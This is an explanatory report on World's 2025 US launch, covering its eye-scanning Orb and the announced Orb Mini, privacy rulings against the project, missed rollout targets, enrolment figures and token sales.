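# World's 2025 United States launch, the Orb Mini and the Visa, Tinder and Razer partnerships

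## What is World, and why did it reach the United States only in 2025?

World is a project that gives people a digital credential to show that they are human and, where the law allows, some cryptocurrency for signing up. To join, a person looks into the Orb, a ball-shaped device that photographs the face and irises. On 30 April 2025, at its "At Last" event in San Francisco's Fort Mason Center, the company behind World announced that Americans could enrol and receive the cryptocurrency from the next day. It also announced Orbs for six cities, a phone-shaped scanner called the Orb Mini, a Visa card for spending the cryptocurrency, a trial with Tinder in Japan, a partnership with the games company Razer, a Texas factory to build Orbs, and loans and prediction markets in World's phone app, according to CoinDesk's *Sam Altman’s World Crypto Project Launches in US With Eye-Scanning Orbs* (2025)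 and *Sam Altman’s Start-Up Launches Eye-Scanning Crypto Orbs in the U.S.*, a New York Times report from the event.

The company behind World is Tools for Humanity, a for-profit business that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, founded in 2019 with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern. Altman is its chairman and Blania its chief executive. It designs the Orb and develops the software, while a separate non-profit, the World Foundation, is responsible for the token, WLD. The project was called Worldcoin until October 2024, and much of the coverage still uses that name for the token. By the San Francisco event, Blania said, roughly 26 million people had signed up for World App, a phone app that holds the credential and a cryptocurrency wallet, and more than 12 million had visited an Orb. Only those who have visited an Orb count as "verified humans".

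TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now*, a cover story published a month after the launch, traces the project to a conversation in 2019. Altman told Blania that AI would soon make it impossible to assume that online content came from a human. He also thought that cryptocurrency would be very important, and that a cryptocurrency network needs many users to be worth anything. He planned to attract them with a token. PayPal had spent less than $10 million building its app and about $70 million on referral rewards, and Altman wanted to offer similar rewards in a currency that the project could issue itself. The plan reserves about three quarters of all WLD tokens for people who enrol or refer others. The rest goes to the company's backers and staff, including Altman and Blania. The founders also hoped that the network might one day pay out a universal basic income, which would require a way to stop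 people from collecting twice.

### From the Orb to the phone

Enrolment takes a few minutes. A new user installs World App, holds a QR code from the app up to the Orb and looks into the lens. The Orb first checks that a living person is there, using an infrared camera, a thermometer and a neural network that runs on the device. A tablet showing someone's picture gives off a different heat pattern from a face, as Nick Pickles, the chief policy officer of Tools for Humanity, explains in Bateman and Pickles (2026), *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast.

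Meanwhile, a telephoto lens takes a close picture of the iris, and software turns it into an iris code, a string of 12,800 ones and zeros. Pickles says the company chose irises because fingerprints start to duplicate once a database grows large enough, and because AI can now imitate voices and faces too well.

The system then compares the new code with those of everybody already enrolled to check whether the person has enrolled before. The whole scheme depends on this check. World turns each iris code into several derived codes, encrypts them and sends each one to a different server. No single derived code leads back to the original, TIME reports. A central list of readable iris codes would make the comparison easy, but would also be a target for thieves.

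A toy example, much simpler than World's real system, shows how that can work. Suppose one digit of an iris code is split between two servers. The first server gets a random digit, 0 or 1. The second gets whichever digit makes the two add up to an odd number if the original is 1, or an even number if it is 0. Each server's digit is random on its own, and recovering the original requires both. Cryptographers have methods for comparing codes split this way without reassembling them.

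The Orb sends the person's encrypted data to the phone and deletes its own copy. Trevor Traina, the company's chief business officer, told Birchall (2026, *How to save the internet*) that he detests the word "scan" and that the Orb takes "a photo, which is then destroyed". The Orb's copy is destroyed, but a signed copy of the face image stays on the phone. A later World product for Zoom calls compares that copy with a fresh selfie and with the video feed (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*).

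An outside app that requests proof receives none of these images. If a dating service asks whether a new member is human, the member opens World App and agrees to share the answer. World App then confirms it with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The service learns that a unique human holds the World ID, and it can tell whether the same World ID has, or once had, an account there, but it does not learn the person's name. Pickles says the design also keeps companies from tracking a person across services.

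### What a World ID can and cannot show

Software can now solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask a visitor to click on every square with a bicycle in it, so they no longer distinguish people from software. Pickles says websites keep them largely because removing old systems costs money. Birchall points out that a passkey, the cryptographic key that many sites now accept in place of a password, proves that somebody controls a device, but one person or one machine could still be running thousands of accounts. Photographs of government documents don't help much either, because image generators can produce a convincing selfie with a flawless driving licence.

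World ID adds a limit of one ID per person. A dating app that expels an abusive member can recognise the same World ID if that person tries to return under another name. Without the limit, one person could verify any number of fake accounts, and each would carry a badge marking it as human.

The guarantee is still narrower than "proof of human" suggests, because it covers the person who enrolled and little of what the account does afterwards. A verified human can post a chatbot's writing, and TIME notes that online spaces might still fill up with AI-generated text and video even if everybody had a World ID. A website that receives only a yes also cannot tell whether the holder has sold the credential, lent it to a friend or handed the account to a bot. Pickles acknowledges that people have tried to share World IDs, and says that protections on the device and across the network work against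 it. He declines to describe them in detail and gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how well they work. The Zoom product suggests that the gap is real, since it adds a live face check to tie the person on the call to the person who enrolled at the Orb. By default, one check keeps the "Human" badge on a Zoom account for 24 hours.

In 2025 Tools for Humanity was also building a way for users to delegate a World ID to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on their behalf. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer, described the plan to TIME. A hair salon, for example, might want to know that a real customer is behind an automated booking. But a delegated ID would show only that a person authorised the agent, so an app that needs a person to be present would have to request proof of that.

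### Why Americans had to wait

Americans could visit an Orb well before 2025, but they could not get WLD, the project's token. When the project launched on 24 July 2023, Fortune (2023) listed Miami and New York among the 35 cities that had the device. A week later, another explainer from Fortune (2023) reported that Altman had ruled out offering tokens in the United States and some other countries for regulatory reasons.

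In *Americans can finally scan their eyeballs for crypto in return*, Weiss (2025) quotes Altman and Blania's launch letter, which said that people would receive WLD "where laws allow" and described the United States as a place where the rules were "less clear". Weiss thinks this probably refers to the crackdown on crypto firms under President Joe Biden and Gary Gensler, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investments such as shares. Anyone who issued a token risked a lawsuit if the SEC decided it was an unregistered security.

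That danger shrank quickly after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Gensler resigned, Trump signed an executive order promoting digital financial technology, and the SEC formed a crypto task force. A podcast from the law firm Skadden (2025) presented the order and the task force as a significant shift in policy. By the end of April, Weiss reports, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had both weakened their crypto litigation units, and the Justice Department had disbanded its unit for crypto investigations. The SEC had also dropped cases against Coinbase, Kraken, Ripple and several others. These actions made the federal government less likely to take a crypto firm to court, though none of them was a new statute. Other crypto firms noticed the change too, and the exchange OKX and the lender Nexo both announced in April that they were returning to the country.

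Blania's own explanation, given to TIME in March 2025, is consistent with this. He credited Trump with making the launch possible by relaxing crypto regulation. A few days earlier, he had attended a dinner with the president at Mar-a-Lago that cost $1 million a head. Blania said that because Altman was "a very high profile target", the company had left the fighting to other firms and planned to "enter the U.S. once the air is clear". By this account, the company waited because of legal risk, and hardly at all because of the state of the technology.

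The federal easing did not make WLD available in every state. New York residents still could not receive it, even though New York had been one of the first places in the country with an Orb.

### The privacy dispute

Outside the United States, the dispute was mainly about biometrics, and it continued after the American launch. On 5 May 2025, four days after service began in the United States, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had gathered in the country, because it had used WLD to induce people to consent. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order on similar grounds, finding that the tokens amounted to "undue influence" and made the consent invalid. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had gone further in May 2024 and found the collection of face and iris images itself "unnecessary and excessive". Torpey, who recounts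 these rulings, also lists Spain, Portugal and Indonesia among the countries that acted against the project, and Fortune (2025) mentions investigations in Germany and Argentina. In November 2025 Thailand ordered the project to stop scanning and to delete the data of 1.2 million people.

Sign-ups of the sort that troubled the Kenyan judges are not hard to find. In a Seoul coffee shop, a TIME reporter watched a 20-year-old student accept the privacy disclosure without reading it. "I just came for the money," the student said on the way out.

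Tools for Humanity replies that it stores no personal or biometric data. That depends on whether the derived codes on the servers count as such data. TIME found that when a user asks for deletion, the company deletes the iris code on the phone but keeps the derived codes, which it regards as anonymous and therefore no longer the user's personal data. The system would still recognise the same person if they went back to an Orb. German regulators saw "fundamental data protection issues" in this and ordered the company to let European users erase the derived codes too. The company appealed, and in May 2025 the regulators were reassessing their decision.

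Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer, defends keeping the codes. If people could erase every trace of themselves, he argues, someone banned from a platform could return with a new World ID, and someone else could collect WLD, sell it, delete the record and enrol again. He is right, because a limit of one per person requires a lasting record of who has already enrolled. But his argument also implies that the critics are right on their main factual point, that enrolment cannot be fully undone.

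Traina told Birchall that misconceptions had spread because the company at first struggled to explain its technical safeguards. That probably explains some of the public unease, but not the Philippine order, because the commission there considered the company's encryption and short data retention and found them insufficient. World disputed the findings and said it would ask the commission to reconsider. Good encryption protects people's data from theft and snooping, but it does not help a person who wants to leave the system or resolve whether a payment undermined their consent.

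### Altman on both sides of the problem

Another complaint concerns Altman's two roles. He runs OpenAI, whose models help to fill the internet with convincing imitations of people, and he chairs the company that offers to tell people and imitations apart. Sceptics were already raising this at the launch, according to *Sam Altman’s Start-Up Launches Eye-Scanning Crypto Orbs in the U.S.* They had more grounds for complaint after OpenAI released its Sora 2 video app in September 2025. Realistic fake videos of Altman himself soon filled the app's feed, as Torpey recalls.

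Altman's answers have been rather thin. On stage he said that the idea for World came before OpenAI, CoinDesk reported. The idea may have, but OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Tools for Humanity in 2019. When TIME raised the problem with him, he first avoided it, saying he thought more about "the good we can create". When pressed, he conceded that if the worry was AI systems passing themselves off as human, "you can call that a downside of AI", though he said he would not naturally put it that way.

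A better defence is that AI imitations would arrive with or without Altman, and somebody would have to deal with them. OpenAI has plenty of competitors, and Perrigo, in *The Orb Will See You Now*, the newsletter that accompanied the TIME story, uses Google's video generator Veo 3 to show how far the technology had come. Divya Siddarth, who founded the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, sees "some issues" with World ID but told TIME that "something in this direction is necessary". These arguments support the product but don't remove Altman's conflict of interest. He stands to gain as AI-generated content spreads, and again if websites pay for a way to tell which accounts have a person behind them.

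His reply to the worry about power is that Tools for Humanity will give it up. The plan is for users to take control of the underlying protocol over time, and for other firms to be free to build rival apps and Orbs. TIME compared that promise with the history of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, added a for-profit arm in 2019 and by 2024 was proposing to dilute its nonprofit board's control. How users would govern World in practice was still unclear in 2025. Tools for Humanity's 2023 white paper had called community governance "perhaps the most formidable challenge of the entire project".

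## How large was the American rollout meant to be, and how far did it get?

World's goal was to place 7,500 Orbs in the United States, enough to give 180 million Americans, more than half the population, access to the network, CoinDesk reported. It planned to start in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Miami, Nashville and San Francisco, then expand to Seattle, Las Vegas, San Diego and Orlando. It would open its own branded shops, called World Spaces, and put Orbs in other companies' premises, including Razer's shops. TIME also mentions gas stations and bodegas. The Texas factory would be in Richardson, a suburb of Dallas.

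If the 180 million were spread evenly, each Orb would serve 24,000 people. At five minutes per person, an Orb could enrol that many in 200 ten-hour days. In practice, Orbs have been much slower. Protos' *World Network is still 988 million sign-ups short* counted 1,510 active Orbs worldwide in March 2025 and an average of 705,000 enrolments a month over the previous eight months, or about 470 per Orb. The true rate was higher, because the number of Orbs had tripled since the year before. But even at twice 470 a month, an Orb would need more than two years to enrol 24,000 people. The 180 million figure makes more sense as an estimate of how many people would have access to an Orb than as a forecast of how many would use one.

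### When the Orbs were due

Accounts of the launch differ on the deadline. CoinDesk gave the end of 2025 for both the 7,500 Orbs and the 180 million people. TIME's cover story said the Orbs would arrive over the following 12 months, and a later TIME newsletter took that to mean May 2026. World's own launch post contains both "12 months" and "12 to 24 months". On the loosest reading, World has until spring 2027, so in December 2026 it could still say the deadline had not passed.

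Some reports treated the target as if World had already met it. Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman’s Eye-Scanning Orb That Verifies Humanness Starts US Rollout*, wrote that thousands of Orbs would be available in the six cities from 1 May. Shibu (2025), in *‘Way for Identifying Humans’*, cited Bloomberg's claim that the company was sending out thousands that week. According to other accounts, 7,000 Orbs were in place on the first day. That is almost certainly wrong, since it would have been more than four times the number active worldwide that March. In late July, the research firm Delphi Digital noted that World was gaining users but still lacked the Orb production and distribution it had been aiming for.

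### What Americans got for enrolling

A new American user would receive 16 WLD for a scan, according to The Verge. With WLD at about $1, that was worth roughly $16. Americans who had registered for World App before the launch got 150 WLD, or about $150, according to Blockworks' *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin gets new Orb Mini and US launch*. WLD also went on sale through exchanges such as Coinbase, according to Heath's *Sam Altman’s eye-scanning project launches cryptocurrency in the US*, so recipients outside New York State could easily turn it into dollars.

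The reward for a scan seems to have grown. By early 2026, World was offering $50 in WLD at its flagship shop on Union Square in San Francisco, according to Gazetteer SF's *Gap falls into crypto*. That is about three times the value of the launch grant, though the two sums may not be comparable, since the $50 could include tokens that World pays out later.

Adrian Ludwig, an executive at Tools for Humanity, thought crypto alone would not draw Americans. Axios (2025) reported that World's executives acknowledged a need for more compelling services, especially in a market like the United States. This makes sense, because $16 in tokens is a small reward for crossing Los Angeles to have one's irises photographed.

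The business model also depends on useful services. When a Los Angeles Times reporter asked at the launch how World would make money, Blania said that large platforms such as social networks and dating apps would one day pay fees to use its proof of human, Biometric Update reported. A platform has little reason to pay while few of its members hold a World ID, and people have little reason to get one while few platforms ask for it. Tokens could help break that deadlock, as could a dense network of Orbs that made enrolment more convenient.

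### How many Orbs arrived

Orbs reached American shops, but in far smaller numbers than planned. Besides the flagship in Union Square, San Francisco got an Orb in the Marina district's Gap clothing store, which reopened in November 2025 after renovations. The Gap Orb was part of Partner Markets, a programme World had started in the second half of the year to put Orbs in popular retail outlets.

A reporter from Gazetteer SF visited the Gap store and found a single Orb on a wall, with a World "retail consultant" sitting beside it to explain how to use it. In June 2025, when the company was starting in Britain, its privacy chief, Kieran, had told Fortune that it would later work with major retailers on self-serve Orbs that people could use like cash machines. An Orb that needs an attendant costs much more to run than a self-serve one, and 7,500 of them would need a large staff.

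No first-hand count of American Orbs in use, or of American sites open, appears to be public, but Biometric Update's *World deploying iris biometric Orbs to more stores in Japan, US* gives 939 Orbs in active use worldwide on 2 March 2026. Even if all of them had been in the United States, World would have had only about an eighth of the 7,500 it had promised. It therefore missed the end-of-2025 deadline by a wide margin, and it would have had to install more than 6,500 Orbs in two months to meet the May deadline.

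The worldwide network also appears to have shrunk by more than a third in a year, from the 1,510 machines that Protos counted to 939, even though the American part was supposed to grow by thousands over that period. World may have changed what it counts as active, or it may have retired old machines. Regulators had also halted its work in several countries, including Thailand and the Philippines.

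By spring the company was making more modest promises than in its earlier plan, which had covered half the country. Sada, the product chief, said that World would soon add enough Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles to put most residents within five to ten minutes of one, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). World would also bring "orb-on-demand", a service it had piloted in Argentina, to San Francisco.

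In October 2026 the company began to offer Orbs to employers. In a sales deck quoted by Torpey, it promises to set one up at a client's office so that any employee can enrol. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reported that financial firms would keep Orbs on their premises for staff who had never used one. Traina, the business chief, had told Birchall in the spring that companies would soon be "inoculating their workforce against the bot disease". With an Orb in the office, World doesn't have to persuade people to make a special trip. But office Orbs do little to provide the public access that World promised at the launch, and an employee whose boss wants the scan may find it harder to refuse than a passing shopper would.

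### How many people enrolled

The available figures suggest that the launch brought in few Americans. World already listed 824,100 verified humans in the United States before it opened there. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* reports that World, when asked about this, said Orbs had previously been available around the country for a "tour". The tour would then account for one in every fifteen verified humans in the world at the time, which seems high.

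Axios, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the number of verified humans in North America at roughly 1.1 million in March 2026. If all of them were in the United States, and if this figure and the earlier one count people in the same way, then about 276,000 Americans enrolled in the first ten months, or fewer than 28,000 a month. The real number is lower if some of the 1.1 million live in Canada or Mexico. The United States alone had 6.7% of all verified humans in April 2025, while the whole of North America had about 6.1% in March 2026, so the American share of the network does not seem to have risen.

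Growth elsewhere was strong for most of 2025. The total reached about 17.5 million in November, according to The Independent's *Sam Altman fails to get eyes on his ‘creepy’ startup*, which cites Business Insider. The total has barely moved since.

| Date | Verified humans worldwide | Active Orbs worldwide | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 6 million | about 500 (implied) | Protos |
| March 2025 | 11.64 million | 1,510 | Protos |
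| 28 April 2025 | 12.35 million | – | Protos |
| November 2025 | about 17.5 million | – | The Independent |
| 2 March 2026 | just under 17.9 million | 939 | Biometric Update |
| 1 June 2026 | nearly 18 million | – | Birchall |

Between the launch and November 2025, World enrolled about 800,000 people a month. Over the next six and a half months it added about 75,000 a month. Part of this fall could be because World took the 1.2 million people covered by Thailand's deletion order off its total. If so, it enrolled about 1.7 million others in that period, and enrolment still slowed to about a third of its earlier pace.

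Some of the larger figures in circulation are not counts of verified humans. Crawford (2026), in *World Expands Global Human Verification in 2025*, cites a user base of nearly 38 million from World's own review of the year, which is the number of World App accounts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman’s eye-scanning orb startup says employees should only care about work*, gives a lower figure of about 13 million people scanned in late November 2025. That figure was probably out of date, since Delphi Digital's data already implied more than 14 million in July.

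### The internal targets

World's ambitions were much larger than its public promises for the United States. In 2021 it predicted it would reach a billion people by 2023. After the 2023 launch, when World had 2 million sign-ups, Altman said he hoped the number would reach 2 billion.

Blania set nearer targets at a staff meeting in January 2025, which Business Insider reported from a recording. He wanted 3,000 more Orbs in order to reach 30 million verifications by the end of the quarter, 100 million by the end of the year and a billion in the longer term, according to the summary in Particle.news' *Tools for Humanity CEO Pushes ‘Mission-Only’ Culture as Orb Targets Lag*. The project had fewer than 12 million verified humans in March 2025 and less than a fifth of the 100 million by the end of the year.

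At the same meeting, Blania told employees that nothing but the mission should matter to them. Sada called Business Insider's account of the work culture "absolutely correct" and advertised the company's open jobs. The internal targets were too unrealistic to be useful for planning. They required World to almost triple its total within three months, after taking eight months to double it. Missing them is less damning than breaking a public promise, though, because an internal target may be partly a way to motivate staff.

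World is even further from its goal of a billion users. Einbinder (2025) reported in Business Insider's *Sam Altman's eye-scanning Orb startup wants to hit a billion users* that by November the project had reached less than 2% of that goal. From April 2025 to April 2026, World gained a little under 6 million verified humans. At 6 million a year, the remaining 982 million would take about 164 years. At the pace of the months after November, they would take more than a thousand. Protos had calculated 117 years in March 2025, so by this measure the goal was further away after the American launch. Enrolment need not grow at a constant rate, though, and one popular service that required a World ID could quickly raise that rate.

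### Too few Orbs or too few takers?

The company blames supply. "We've been Orb-constrained," Traina told TIME in February 2026. Two months later he told Benzinga that there were "only so many" Orbs "in the world" and that World faced "a logistics issue" as well as a regulatory one. Benzinga's headline was *Sam Altman-Founded World Network Bottlenecked By Nvidia Chips*, but Traina described a shortage of finished Orbs and mentioned their Nvidia chips as one of the things that make them sophisticated.

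A chip shortage is still plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's exposure to Asian supply chains for components hits 90%* describes a shortage of Jetson modules, the small computers that Nvidia makes for robots and similar devices. Memory shortages were ending production of older modules, and newer ones needed the same scarce parts. But Tom's Hardware does not connect this with World, and a lack of new chips cannot explain why fewer Orbs were active in March 2026 than a year before, because the existing Orbs already had their chips.

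There are also signs of weak demand. In Japan, Orbs at more than 150 relaxation studios had enrolled 20,000 people by March 2026, or about 130 per studio. It is unclear how long each Orb had been there, but the network doesn't seem to have been short of machines. Axios wrote in April that World had struggled to convince everyday internet users to sign up. Sada argues in Nusca's newsletter that people also needed time to trust earlier biometric systems such as Apple's Touch ID. The comparison is limited, because Touch ID came built into a phone that people were buying anyway and saved them from typing a passcode several times a day. Using an Orb requires a trip, and until recently people could do little with the verification they got.

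Traina told TIME that calls from businesses had surged after Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral early in 2026. TIME asked the company for data to support this but had received none by the time it published.

Both explanations probably hold, in different places. World did not have enough Orbs to put 7,500 in the United States. But if Americans had been queuing for the few available, the company would have had good reason to move Orbs there from countries with less demand, and the North American total would probably have risen faster.

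World responded by making the Orb optional for some purposes. Its April 2026 upgrade lets people verify themselves with a selfie, a government document or an Orb, and each company that uses World ID decides which of these to accept. This removes the bottleneck for services that require only a light check, but a selfie is weaker evidence than an Orb scan that a person has enrolled only once.

### Layoffs and a smaller token sale

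In June 2026 Tools for Humanity told staff by email that it was cutting jobs. Business Insider obtained the email, and Futurism quotes its references to "the next step of our company strategy and operating priorities" and to changes in "some roles and teams". The company did not disclose how many people would lose their jobs. TechSpot put its workforce at more than 500 and said managers were due to explain more at a town hall meeting. Futurism linked the cuts to the company's trouble finding a market for the Orb. That may be right, but the email does not give this reason, and a company moving from shops to corporate clients might cut jobs anyway.

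World was still raising money, although less of it. In May 2025, within weeks of the American launch, it raised $135 million by selling WLD to investors. In July 2026 the World Foundation sold another $52.5 million worth, with the crypto investment firm Pantera Capital as the lead buyer. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reported that the tokens were locked, so the buyers have to wait before they can sell them. The stated purpose of the sale was to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

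The sale shows that some professional investors still believed in the project more than a year after the launch. It is weaker evidence that World ID can pay for itself, since the money came from selling tokens rather than from the platform fees Blania had described. Torpey notes that by October 2026 WLD was trading about 95% below its peak. At a lower price, the foundation has to sell more tokens to raise the same amount, and World has to give people more of them to make visiting an Orb worth their time.

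## What is the Orb Mini, and did it ship?

The Orb Mini, a second, smaller scanner about the size and shape of a phone, was part of World's plan to enrol people faster. World said it would raise enrolment capacity tenfold. Rich Heley, chief device officer of Tools for Humanity and a former Apple director, unveiled it at the San Francisco event. The company planned to release it in 2026, but by early December of that year there was no sign that it had.

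### What Heley showed

TechCrunch describes the Orb Mini as a portable device with two large sensors on the front for scanning a person's eyes, while a writer at Blockworks saw the sensors on the back. Both may mean the same side, since an operator would presumably look at a screen while the sensors faced the person being scanned. Thomas Meyerhoff, a former Apple designer, helped design the device. A company spokesperson said its main purpose was to verify more people, not necessarily to run apps, make calls or send texts, but that its eventual functions were still unclear.

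The Mini would enrol people, as the Orb does. TechCrunch's description of it as a device to help people tell a human from an AI agent makes it sound like a detector instead.

World gave few technical details of the Mini, but it has published many for the full-size Orb. The model that reached American shops in 2025 debuted in October 2024 with 30% fewer parts than its predecessor, a change meant to make it cheaper and easier to build. Its maker, Tools for Humanity, says on its website that the Orb has a telephoto lens with a movable mirror, several kinds of sensor for detecting fraud, and a secure element, a separate chip that signs data cryptographically.

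| | Full-size Orb, 2025 | Orb Mini, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Ball | Phone-shaped, portable |
| Optics | Telephoto lens with a movable mirror | Two large sensors |
| Sensors for detecting fraud | Visible-light, infrared, thermal and 3D | No details given |
| Computer | Nvidia Jetson | "Smartphone architecture" |
| Signing hardware | Secure element | No details given |
| Who runs it | Staff, or the user at a self-service Orb | Operators; other uses undecided |
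| Availability | US shops from May 2025 | Planned for 2026 |

Shrinking the Orb to this size is difficult because of the power its computer needs. The full-size Orb's computer has listed power settings of 10 to 40 watts. A large phone battery stores about 19 watt-hours, enough to run that computer for under two hours at the lowest setting and under half an hour at the highest, not counting the cameras and screen. The Mini would need a chip that uses less power or would have to do its heavy computing in short bursts. A phone chip would also make World less dependent on the scarce Nvidia modules in its full-size Orbs, although the company does not seem to have given that as a reason.

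### What it was for

World's chief executive, Blania, wanted a cheaper scanner that could be made in larger numbers. He told reporters that the Mini would make it easier for operators "who do that as a job, probably" to go onto campuses and verify people there, according to Biometric Update. An Orb in a shop can scan only the people who come to it, and most people don't. In the months before the American launch, the average Orb was enrolling between 16 and 30 people a day. Scanning that many took a few hours at most, so faster scanning would have done little to raise the number. A tenfold increase would have required far more scanners, or taking them to places where people already were.

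World would still have needed almost 12 years to reach its largest goal of a billion people if it had enrolled them at ten times its pace before the launch, assuming enough people wanted to enrol.

It is less clear who would own these scanners. In a reply to the research firm Forrester, World described a future in which people could verify themselves at retail counters, through community groups and with "consumer hardware". But verification happens only once, so someone who bought a Mini for personal use would no longer need it after the first few minutes. To stay useful, the device would have to let its owner earn money by enrolling other people, or do something else as well.

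Blania had two ideas for that. He told TechCrunch that the company aimed eventually to turn the Mini into a mobile payment terminal. A shopkeeper has a reason to keep a payment terminal on the counter even if nobody enrols that day, and customers could get a World ID without making a special trip. His other idea was to sell the sensor technology to other manufacturers. He said World had chosen a smartphone architecture partly so that its sensor modules would fit more easily into other devices' webcams.

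Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, published the week after the launch, gives a good reason to doubt the second idea. Most identity checks use the cameras and fingerprint readers phones already have. An iris scanner adds cost, and customers have traditionally refused to pay extra for such features. Forrester's example, Microsoft's InfoCard, is odd because it was mainly software, but the argument holds up without it. A laptop maker would need a better reason to add an iris module than a check each owner makes once.

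### Why World did not simply use phones

World has said it built its own hardware because phone cameras and other existing means did not meet its requirements. At the launch, Blania said there was "basically no other way" to solve the problem. The Orb Mini unveiled there looked like a phone, which was slightly awkward given World's case for custom hardware.

An ordinary phone camera is poorly suited to this job, so the contradiction is smaller than it seems. Dark brown irises show little of their texture in visible light and much more in near-infrared, which phone cameras normally filter out. World also has a harder matching task than face unlock on a phone, because it compares each new iris code with everybody's, while the phone compares its owner's face with one stored record.

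Suppose two different people's codes match by accident once in a billion comparisons. The system would wrongly turn away about 1.8% of newcomers with 18 million people enrolled, and about 63% with a billion enrolled. World could demand a closer match before refusing anyone, but then it would miss more people who came back for a second World ID. Sharper images reduce both kinds of error, so World needs good optics much more than a phone maker does.

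Forrester also notes that alcohol dilates the pupil and may cause iris scanners to reject the right person. At an Orb, if drink or an eye disorder altered the iris code enough, the system might instead fail to recognise someone who had already enrolled and give them another World ID. A portable scanner used in poor light and unsteady hands would have to be at least as reliable as an Orb fixed to a shop wall.

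World's case against identity documents is stronger than its case against phones. World told Forrester that more than half of the world's population lacks documents that can be verified digitally, and that there is no global system to check them. Documents are also weak evidence of uniqueness, since a person with two nationalities can hold two valid passports.

None of this requires a spherical device. Biometric Update reported later in 2025 that World had openly admitted designing the Orb to get attention. The phone-shaped Mini suggests that the company objected to the cameras inside phones, not to the shape of phones.

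### A scanner in private hands

The harder problem with the Mini is fraud. World pays people to enrol, and a World ID can help a fake account look human, so a portable scanner would have to prevent cheating even by the person holding it.

The scanner must first check that the eye is live. World told Forrester that the Orb runs its checks on the device and that its thermal sensors and fraud detection make attacks costly and complex. Forrester was unconvinced and expected the personal Orb to have the same weakness as the iris scanner Samsung put in a phone in 2016, which somebody fooled within a year using a photograph of an eye with a contact lens laid on top.

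That prediction goes further than the evidence, because World had not published a list of the Mini's sensors, and a thermal sensor might well detect a photograph. But cheating World would in one way be easier than cheating Samsung. A thief needs a picture of the owner's eye to unlock a stolen phone, whereas someone seeking an extra World ID could use a picture of almost any eye not yet enrolled, then repeat the process with another. The check for earlier enrolments would not help, because each eye would be new to World. Someone with a Mini at home could also practise for weeks with no shop assistant watching.

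Tampering with the scanner would be even worse. The Orb's secure element signs data so that World's servers can tell whether it came from a genuine device. If an attacker extracted the signing key, or fed false images into the device before the signing step, they could send the servers data for any number of invented people with valid signatures. World could block the device once it noticed, but it would then have to decide what to do about everyone who had enrolled on it, because real customers and invented ones would look alike.

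World's safeguards for the Orb include tamper monitoring, internal testing, audits and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The company has also open-sourced much of the Orb's hardware and software. Publishing the design helps outsiders find mistakes, but it cannot prove that a particular portable scanner still matches that design.

Operators are another risk, which better sensors do little to reduce. A dishonest operator could rush people past the privacy disclosure, enrol children, or pay passers-by to hand over their new World IDs. World already had this kind of trouble with its existing Orbs. Biometric Update says that many of the allegations against the project concerned inadequate explanations at Orb stations and the possible scanning of under-18s. Jackson recalls that a crypto security firm claimed in 2023 to have found a flaw that let unverified people become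 Orb operators.

World mentioned trained operators in its reply to Forrester, and in May 2025 Tools for Humanity was still the only distributor of Orbs. But it planned eventually to let third parties distribute Orbs and issue World IDs. World did not explain at the launch how it would vet, pay or supervise people who carried a Mini around a campus. An operator who earned money for each enrolment would have a strong incentive to hurry, and courts and regulators were already objecting to how World obtained consent at sites it could supervise much more easily.

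### Jokes, and a move towards phones

Much of the early reaction was about the Mini's looks. Biometric Update compared it to a steamrolled virtual-reality headset, and Blockworks called it an "eyephone". TechCrunch raised the possibility of a link with the AI device that OpenAI was reportedly developing, but could not establish whether there was one.

By July 2025, Biometric Update's *World’s latest phone-sized updates throw doubt on future of big shiny Orb* was arguing that World was slowly moving away from the Orb and wanted its technology to fit into ordinary phones. It cited the Mini and two pieces of software. One was a pilot of Deep Face, a World App tool for confirming that the person on the other end of a conversation is real. The other, a feature from October 2024, lets people store information from a passport's chip on their phone and use it to prove their age or nationality anonymously.

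The software was weaker evidence than it looked, because only someone who had already been to an Orb could answer a Deep Face request, though anyone could send one. World was making its credential more useful on phones, but it still relied on the Orb to issue the strongest form.

Later events partly supported Biometric Update. By April 2026 a company using World ID could accept a selfie or a government document instead of an Orb scan, and neither needs a special scanner. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks that World launched in October, including liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. So World did move towards phones, but through software for phones people already own. It still provided an Orb where a client wanted stronger proof. The investment firm VanEck was testing one in its office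 by April, Axios reported, and by October World was offering to install them for other employers.

### Where the Mini stood in December 2026

World put the full-size Orb in American shops during launch week in 2025 but only announced the Mini. TechRadar's *Sam Altman's newest venture has built a robot to decide if you're human* said that World was rolling out the Mini in the United States, which could lead readers who saw only the launch coverage to think it had been on sale since then.

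No evidence has emerged since then that the Mini has been released, publicly tested, renamed or given a new date. World does not appear to have cancelled it either. Tools for Humanity says on its website that it is "currently developing" the device, but the page is undated and its timeline stops in 2025, so it may be old. The company's developer documentation page, *About the Orb*, links to the Orb's software, hardware and schematics but lists nothing for the Mini.

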